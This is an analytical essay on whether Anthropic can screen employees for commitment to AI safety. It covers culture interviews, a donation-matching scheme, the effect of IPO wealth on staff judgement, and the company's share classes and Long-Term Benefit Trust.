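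A good interviewer could still learn something from the question, for instance by asking what evidence would persuade the applicant that Anthropic should stop. Someone who has thought about AI safety for years will probably have a detailed answer. Asking the question also warns applicants about what they may be joining. If some withdraw, the company doesn't need to work out their motives. But few people are likely to turn down a very well-paid job over a remote possibility.

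Candidates also have to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. This is harder to fake, because the candidate would have to invent a story. According to Exponent, which publishes a commercial guide to the interviews, interviewers may spend several minutes on follow-up questions to a single answer, and often ask what the candidate would do differently. A true story holds up better under such questioning. But the interviewer usually can't check it, and someone who wants the job for the money may have a true story about behaving well at a previous company.

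### When the stock question began

Two former employees told Mills that the question was not previously part of the process, but posts on Blind indicate that candidates heard it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in a video posted about two years earlier that the company had held culture interviews "since day one". She was talking about the interview as a whole, so her remark doesn't establish when this question was added.

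All these accounts may be true. Without a fixed script, some interviewers could have asked the question in 2025 while others did not, and the former employees may have left before it became common.

The date helps show whether the question was a response to the coming IPO. Fore wrote that Anthropic was reportedly "now" asking it, which makes it sound new. Outlook Business reported that the two former employees disputed that the question was part of the hiring process at all, which Mills had not written. If the posts on Blind are right, Anthropic was already asking some candidates about a collapse in the share price well before the summer of 2026.

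### How much a good interview can achieve

Suppose half of all applicants are committed, and 90 per cent of them pass the culture interview, along with 20 per cent of the others. Out of every 100 applicants, 45 committed and 10 uncommitted people pass, so 82 per cent of those who pass are committed. If coaching raises the pass rate of the uncommitted to 60 per cent, 30 of them pass and the committed share falls to 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the employer chose at random.

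The odds that someone who passes is committed equal the odds for applicants in general multiplied by the ratio of the two pass rates. Before coaching, that ratio is 90 to 20, or 4.5, so even odds become 4.5 to 1. After coaching, the ratio falls to 1.5, so even odds become only 1.5 to 1.

The result also depends on the share of applicants who are committed. The table varies that share and keeps the pass rate of committed applicants at 90 per cent.

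| Committed share of applicants | Committed share of those who pass, if 20% of the others pass | Committed share of those who pass, if 60% of the others pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 82% | 60% |
| 25% | 60% | 33% |
| 10% | 33% | 14% |

An interview that worked well for years can therefore start to pass mostly uncommitted people without getting any worse at detecting commitment. If a rising share price cut the proportion of applicants who were committed from half to a tenth, the proportion among those who pass would drop from 82 to 33 per cent, even if nobody paid for coaching.

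A second interview would help if it caught uncommitted applicants whom the first had missed. At the pass rates for uncoached applicants, two independent interviews would raise the committed share from 10 per cent of applicants to 69 per cent of those who pass both. But the same rehearsed answer may work on both interviewers, in which case the second interview would add little.

### What coaching does to the interview

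Committed and uncommitted applicants have the same strong incentive to pay for coaching, which costs about $4,000. For a job that pays $200,000 a year more than the applicant's present one, coaching is worth buying if it raises the chance of an offer by two percentage points, even counting only the first year's salary.

Mills, citing Bloomberg, mentioned private coaching and mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies. Much of that is presumably technical, and it is unclear how much is about values. But advice on the culture interview is easy to find. According to Exponent's guide, a strong candidate takes responsibility for mistakes and habitually thinks about risks that could arise later, and an applicant can learn to give that impression in a few evenings.

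Coaching can also help committed people who interview badly. Leonstaff, another commercial site with advice for applicants, claims that most candidates fail at the values round, and that this is because they are unprepared for such detailed questions, not because their values are bad. Sites like this have an interest in making preparation sound essential, but a thoughtful engineer may never have had to explain a moral decision to a stranger.

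Suppose that 45 per cent of committed applicants and 20 per cent of the others pass without coaching, and that coaching doubles both rates. Committed applicants are still 2.25 times as likely to pass, so passing is as strong evidence of commitment as before, and the interview rejects fewer committed people. Coaching weakens that evidence only if it raises the pass rate of the uncommitted by a larger proportion. It probably does, because committed applicants already have real answers and need less help, but we can only guess the size of the effect without actual pass rates.

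### The complaint about conformity

An employer that interviews for values can also turn away committed people who disagree with it. Republic World's *‘Support Open Source, Get Rejected?’* describes an online row over "culture bias" at Anthropic, which began when an old anonymous account of an interview resurfaced. Open source means publishing software or AI models for anyone to use and change. A person can sincerely believe that this openness makes AI safer, so rejecting an applicant for that belief would test agreement rather than commitment. However, one anonymous account can't establish why Anthropic rejected anyone.

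The complaint matters more at a safety company, which needs employees who will object when its leaders are making a mistake. The interviewers are employees themselves and may mistake agreement with their own views for commitment. Suppose 20 out of 100 committed applicants disagree with an important company policy. If interviewers pass 90 per cent of those who agree with it but only 45 per cent of those who don't, 72 supporters and nine dissenters get through. The dissenters' share falls from 20 per cent to 11 per cent, and some of the nine may have learned to keep quiet.

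Fore quoted a passage from Anthropic's statement of values that says a shared purpose lets employees "act swiftly together" instead of pursuing competing goals. A company can insist on a common purpose and still let people argue about how to achieve it, just as a hospital can require its doctors to care about patients without requiring them to agree on every treatment. Exponent's account of the interview offers some support for this, because it lists speaking candidly about difficult subjects and handling critical feedback among the qualities interviewers want.

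The reply works well for disagreements about software or research methods. It works less well for disagreements about Anthropic's basic strategy, which is to build frontier AI to make the technology safer. Many people who share the stated purpose think this strategy is a mistake, including some of the people most worried about AI. An interviewer who took their doubts for a lack of commitment would reject applicants who might readily accept worthless shares.

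### How Anthropic matches gifts of shares

People's sacrifices are better evidence of their motives than their interview answers. A costly signal is an act that shows commitment because an uncommitted person would find the sacrifice too great. Several years of badly paid work on AI safety before the boom would qualify, since hardly anyone could have done it in the hope of getting rich at Anthropic. But far too few people have done such work to staff a company of 5,300.

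Any employee with equity can give some of it away. People who joined by 2024 can pledge up to half of their equity and get a three-to-one match. People who joined later can pledge up to a quarter and get a one-to-one match.

Anthropic's largest possible contribution is six times as great under the older terms as under the newer ones. On a grant worth $1 million, an employee with the older terms can pledge $500,000, and Anthropic adds $1.5 million. An employee with the newer terms can pledge $250,000, and Anthropic adds another $250,000.

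Anthropic pays for the match in its own Class N shares, according to Pollard. Before the IPO, The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* pointed out that other shareholders bear the cost, which appears in the accounts as a non-cash expense. Each existing share then represents a smaller part of the company.

Canelakes cited an estimate by the technology site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion. At a share price of $95, Anthropic would have to add stock worth roughly $53 billion, which is about 560 million shares, or some 3 per cent of the company.

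Anthropic has not publicly explained why it reduced the match for newer staff, but cost is a plausible reason. Under the older terms, matching a recruit's maximum pledge would have cost shareholders one and a half times the recruit's grant. With thousands of people joining and the share price rising, the total could have become very large.

### What a pledge proves

With a one-to-one match, a charity receives $2 for each dollar an employee gives, so each dollar it receives costs the employee 50 cents. With a three-to-one match, the cost is 25 cents. Tax relief on the gift can reduce it further.

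Suppose an employee values a dollar given to charity as much as v dollars kept, and the company adds m shares for each share the employee gives. The employee gains by pledging if v(1 + m) > 1, or equivalently if v > 1/(1 + m). Without a match, only people who value a dollar for charity at more than a dollar of their own will give. A one-to-one match lowers that threshold to 50 cents, and a three-to-one match lowers it to 25 cents.

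Matching therefore persuades more people to pledge but makes each pledge weaker evidence of commitment. A pledge is still some evidence, because a person who cares nothing for charity loses every dollar they give, however much the company adds.

Since Anthropic cut its match, applicants who plan to give money away have less reason to prefer it to a lab that doesn't match donations. But a pledge from a newer employee is stronger evidence of commitment than the same pledge from a colleague on the older, more generous terms.

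Giving money away is less of a sacrifice for wealthy people. Someone with $40 million in shares who pledges a quarter still has $30 million and may hardly notice the difference. A pledge may also win colleagues' approval at a company where so many people make one.

A pledge is a costly signal of commitment only if the employee can't take it back. Canelakes described the co-founders' revocable promises as the least certain part of Anthropic's giving and the employees' gifts as closer to reaching charities. Even so, Pollard reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the shares may then go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later. The money can stay in such a fund for years, but the donor has already given it up, so the gift is still a costly signal.

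Generosity is also not quite the trait Anthropic needs, because an employee might give millions to prevent malaria and care little about the risks of AI. Donations were a more direct measure of commitment to the job in Deserranno's Ugandan experiment, because the women were health workers giving to a health charity.

The signal would weaken if Anthropic began to reward it. Suppose the company hired only people who agreed to give away a quarter of their shares. An applicant who cared only about money and could choose between $4 million in Anthropic shares and $2 million elsewhere would pledge and keep $3 million. The current scheme avoids this problem as long as pledging does not help anyone get hired or promoted.

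### Take-up among newer employees

Anthropic announced a new charitable fund in October in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). In a passage quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), the company put participation in its matching programme at "approximately half" of employees. A breakdown by the year employees joined would be more useful for judging Amodei's reported worry, but none appears to be public.

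The overall figure sets limits on the share of later hires who joined the programme. Half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would be 2,650 people. If all 940 or so who were there at the end of 2024 had stayed and joined, the other 1,710 participants would have come from the 4,360 who arrived later, or 39 per cent of them. If none of the earlier employees joined, the share would be 61 per cent. The true share is probably nearer 39 per cent, because earlier employees have a much better match.

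This is some of the best public evidence about the newcomers' motives, and it counts against the idea that nearly all of them care only about money. At least around two in five seem to have pledged some of their shares on terms that cost them 50 cents, before tax, for every dollar a charity receives. But "approximately half" is a loose figure, and if the true share is 45 per cent, the lower limit falls to 33 per cent. Someone who pledges only a handful of shares also counts as a participant.

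TechCrunch estimates that $23 billion in pledges would draw $53 billion in matching shares. That would require about $15 billion to qualify for the three-to-one match and $8 billion for the one-to-one match, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged value would come from people who joined by 2024. This doesn't mean newcomers are less generous, because earlier employees have had longer to build up shares, can pledge twice as large a fraction of them and get a better match.

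Even a simple count of participants could mislead. Suppose two groups of 100 employees have identical motives. In each, 40 people value a dollar for charity at more than 50 cents, 30 at between 25 and 50 cents, and 30 at less than 25 cents. If one group is offered the three-to-one match and the other the one-to-one match, 70 people will pledge in the first group and only 40 in the second. A chief executive who saw those figures might conclude that the newer employees were less committed, when the only difference was the price of giving.

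It would be fairer to compare people hired in 2025 with people hired in 2026, who have the same match, at the same point after joining. If half of the 2025 hires had pledged within six months but only a quarter of the 2026 hires had, that would support the reported worry about people who joined as the IPO approached. Anthropic should already be able to make this comparison, since it has to know who pledged, and on which terms, to work out how many shares to add.

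## What large shareholdings do to staff and to company decisions

Most of Anthropic's employees became rich on 19 November 2026, when its shares, priced at $83, opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The August remark was about why people join Anthropic, but this wealth could also change how employees behave once they are there, including those who joined when the shares were worth very little.

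### What the shares were worth

Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reported from Anthropic's registration papers that employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and about 1.1 billion other equity awards. At $83 a share, the average option was worth $80.09 and all the options about $144 billion. If the other awards are shares that cost the employee nothing, they were worth about $91 billion. The total would then be roughly $235 billion, or an average of $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, reached almost the same average from a total of $232 billion.

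Most employees have far less than $44 million. Hill, a firm that invests in private companies, made the best-known estimates of how the wealth is spread. It estimated that nearly every employee had more than $1 million and that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million. It put 598 people, not counting the founders, at $100 million or more (Fore, 2026, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.*). CNBC's figure for that last group was "at least 400", which is compatible with Hill's.

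If Hill is right, at least 2,500 of the 5,300 employees had less than $10 million, so the median employee had about $10 million or less, under a quarter of the average. The top 598, 11 per cent of the staff, held at least $60 billion, a quarter of the total, and probably much more. For instance, if the bottom 2,500 averaged $5 million each and the middle 2,200 averaged $30 million, the top 600 would average about $260 million and own two-thirds of the total.

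These are estimates from a model, not a count of actual holdings. Some of the equity belongs to former employees, whom Cameron includes among the winners. If they held a tenth of it, the average for current staff would fall to $40 million. Totals like these also normally include awards that have not yet vested.

Published totals differ by just over $200 billion, mainly because they use different share prices and some include the founders.

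| Published total | Share price | Who is included | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $232 billion | $83 | Employees without the founders | Fore, 19 November |
| Close to $250 billion | $83 | Holders of options and awards | Cameron |
| Over $270 billion | $97.17 | Holders of options and awards | Cameron |
| $433 billion | $97.17 | Employees and the seven founders | Fore, 23 November |
| About $350 billion | About $88 | Employees and the seven founders | Fore, 23 November |

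The first four figures roughly agree. Cameron's lower total appears to be 2.9 billion options and awards multiplied by $83, without subtracting the $5 billion or so that employees must pay to exercise their options. The founders each own about 240 million shares, together worth $163 billion at the first day's closing price. Adding the staff's $277 billion gives $440 billion, close to the $433 billion in the table.

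The last figure in the table, $350 billion, does not match the fall in the share price. The price drops about 9 per cent, from $97.17 to $88, but the total drops 19 per cent. At $88 the same holdings should still be worth around $390 billion, so the last figure is either too low or leaves something out.

### Early and late arrivals

An average of $2.91 means most of the options date from when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its present value. Someone who joined in August 2026 came in at a much higher price. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in a late-May funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and the IPO valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Roughly $105 billion of the increase was new money from the IPO and a private share sale held at the same time, going by the amounts in Zinner's *Anthropic After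 the IPO* (2026). If both valuations count shares in the same way, a share was worth about $57 in the May round.

If an engineer received $1 million in shares at $2.91 each on the day they joined, those shares would have been worth $28.5 million at the IPO price. The same grant to an engineer who joined when the price was $57 would have been worth about $1.5 million.

A gain of nearly half within three months is still attractive, and in August it was likely enough to tempt someone with no interest in AI safety. The figures therefore do not refute Amodei's reported worry about new recruits. But people's motives for joining are separate from how much they could lose later, and newcomers are the smaller problem in that respect. A safety decision that took a quarter off the share price would cost the early engineer about $7 million and the August recruit less than $400,000.

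The early engineer probably joined for better reasons, since few people in 2022 could have counted on such a windfall. But that is better evidence of the engineer's character then than of how the same person will judge an ambiguous test result now, with $28.5 million depending on it. If large sums distort judgement, Anthropic should worry most about its founders and longest-serving employees, whom careful recruitment can no longer affect.

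However, a loss of $400,000 may hurt the August recruit more, because the recruit may still have a mortgage to pay while the colleague has enough money for life. There are also far more newcomers, so their attitudes have more effect on what it is like to work at the company.

### Whether wealth binds people or frees them

Employees whose wealth depends on the share price could resist anything that might lower it. Wealthy employees could also feel freer to leave, since they no longer need the salary, or to stay and object, since they no longer fear dismissal.

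These predictions are compatible because they concern different losses. An employee with $2 million in Anthropic shares and a $400,000 salary would lose the equivalent of 20 per cent of their shares if they lost a year's salary. For an employee with the same salary and $40 million in shares, the figure would be 1 per cent. A 25 per cent fall in the share price would cost each of them a quarter of their shares' value. If people mind losses roughly in proportion to what they own, getting richer makes them care less about losing their salary, but no less about a given percentage fall in the share price.

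Employees become less dependent on the share price only when they sell. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first trading day, and can sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore. If the employee with $40 million sold the full 45 per cent and kept the proceeds in cash, a 25 per cent fall in the share price would reduce the $40 million by 14 per cent instead of 25.

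Someone who resigns normally keeps whatever equity has vested, so the lock-up does not keep people at the company. Only unvested equity gives them a reason to stay. Early employees may have relatively little of it left, while almost all the equity of someone who joined in August is unvested.

Anthropic's staff will therefore be unusually exposed to the share price until sometime in 2027. If money makes people reluctant to accept a costly safety decision, the effect should be strongest in the months just after the IPO.

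### Whether employees will leave

On the morning of the IPO, The Information's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave. Two weeks after trading began, it is too early to tell. Employees who plan to leave have good reason to wait for their next vesting date, and those who want to fund a start-up or a long holiday may wait until they can sell the second block of shares. A wave of departures would more likely come in 2027.

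Departures would probably also start with the people whose motives Amodei has least reason to doubt. Early employees have the most vested wealth, so they can best afford to leave, and a researcher who joined to make AI safe might decide that a charity or a new institute is now a better place to do that. A recruit who came for the money would stay until the shares had vested. The IPO could therefore lower the proportion of staff who are committed to the mission, even if nobody's motives changed.

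A fall in the share price would give newer staff more reason to leave than early staff. If the price dropped to $50, the recruit who received $1 million of shares at $57 would hold about $880,000, which is less than Anthropic had promised and easy for a competitor to beat. The early engineer would still have $17 million. So if Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and the share price fell, some newer staff might leave even if they had no view on the delay. Anthropic already warns investors in its prospectus about the intense competition for staff. When its leaders considered the delay, they would know they could lose engineers as well as customers.

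### Objections from staff

The clearest case of an Anthropic employee acting against the company's commercial interest is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices. He left about ten weeks before the IPO, despite a strong financial reason to wait. Axios did not report how much equity he gave up. He would have lost any unvested equity but would normally have kept the rest, so the loss could have been large or fairly small.

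His colleagues' actions are better evidence about the people who remain. Several of them endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. They risked their managers' displeasure, and their own shares would have lost value if the criticism had put investors off. At least some employees with a great deal to gain from a smooth IPO were therefore willing to risk disrupting it. But they were a small part of a company of 5,300, and news reports would not show how many others stayed silent because of their shares.

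Far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter, which asked the US government to back international work on tools for slowing AI development. The 1,171 signatories came from several companies, and even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been less than a quarter of its staff. Anthropic's employees also had little to lose by signing, because tools that would slow every lab at once would not put Anthropic behind its competitors, and so employees would not expect their shares to suffer much compared with OpenAI's. The letter was not a protest against Amodei either, who called for a slowdown himself in September. A much better test of Anthropic's employees would have been a letter asking the company to slow down alone, which Mowshowitz thinks it would not do.

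*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) gave the strongest account of researchers' power, reporting that a small group of elite scientists had become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in the debate over AI safety and regulation. Most of Curi's examples come from OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI staff also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting it, and it had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI said its policy follows what it sees in its technology. Curi also reported that executives were adapting to public hostility and the likelihood of some regulation, which would have pushed them in the same direction even without pressure from staff.

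Curi wrote that researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. This is the best evidence against the fear that rich employees will always defend revenue, because employees who cared only about the share price would have wanted the company to settle. During the expensive dispute over military use of Claude, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended.

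This doesn't prove that wealth made anyone braver. Curi said the researchers have leverage because a lab needs them to build better models and there are very few of them. That scarcity also explains their pay. A researcher whom three other labs want to hire can safely criticise the chief executive even with no savings, while an administrator with $5 million in shares may feel much less secure.

Scarce skills give employees only limited protection. The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying that they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs. Whatever the facts, an employee considering a public objection would have noticed the dismissals and had unvested shares to think about.

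### What the prospectus says about safety and profit

Anthropic's leaders have often said that the mission comes first, but the company's legal duty is weaker. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it must "balance" the mission, its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. This duty permits the directors to give up profit for safety but does not require them to do so in any particular case. Directors who released a model on schedule could say that they had balanced all three interests.

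Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that the concern exists "within our organization". The second statement is an unusual one to make to investors, since it implies that some of the people building the product believe it could be disastrous and may act on that belief. However, companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning in a prospectus is poor evidence of what a company will do. Mowshowitz read the same document and thought Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

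He also inferred from the business plan that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Many people who worry about AI most want that work slowed. If investors bought shares believing the work was essential, halting it could lower the share price more than delaying an ordinary product would. A fall of a quarter from the IPO price would cost holders of staff equity about $60 billion.

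### Employees' votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Who does the balancing depends on voting power, which Anthropic has separated from financial ownership to an unusual degree. It has five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026) described after the filing in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
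| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

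Employees' ordinary shares can make them rich but give them almost no say in company decisions. Staff options and awards come to about 16 per cent of the company at the IPO valuation, a larger economic interest than Amazon's or Google's, but the founders can outvote all Class A holders combined. Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders control their single Class F share. Anthropic justified this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If the founders cannot form a majority, the share follows the way the Class A votes divide, and only then could employees' shares help decide the outcome. The Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

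The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the Trust fills the other four through its Class T share. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they are the one group in this structure that a falling share price would not hurt. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. To hold back a dangerous model, they would have to act through the directors they elect.

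It is unclear how readily they would. Anthropic describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Lichtenberg names four trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

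Class E stock gives employees a formal role in company decisions. It pays nothing and carries votes only on a few matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Those votes are important if, as Mowshowitz reads the structure, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Before the IPO, investors held the comparable power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of them could end the Trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found no such mechanism in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the Trust's own agreement, which is not public.

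Moving that power from investors to employees seems to help the mission, since staff are more likely than an investment fund to care about it. It also means the founders need support from outside their own circle to set the Trust aside. But although Class E stock itself pays nothing, the people who vote it also own options and shares worth about $235 billion, so they still have a financial interest in the company's profits.

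The conflict would be sharpest if the Trust's directors insisted on delaying a model and the founders wanted to release it. Employees would then have to choose between siding with the Trust, which has no money at stake, and protecting their own wealth. Those who cared about the mission could stop the founders by refusing to go along, which is a stronger objection than a letter or a resignation, but employees who had come for the shares would have an obvious reason to support the release.

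The newcomers' influence depends on how votes are allocated. If each employee had one vote, people who joined after 2024 would cast at least 82 per cent of the votes. Under a simple majority rule, the founders would then need many of those votes to win the employees' consent, and the recruits' reasons for joining could determine whether the Trust's judgement stood.
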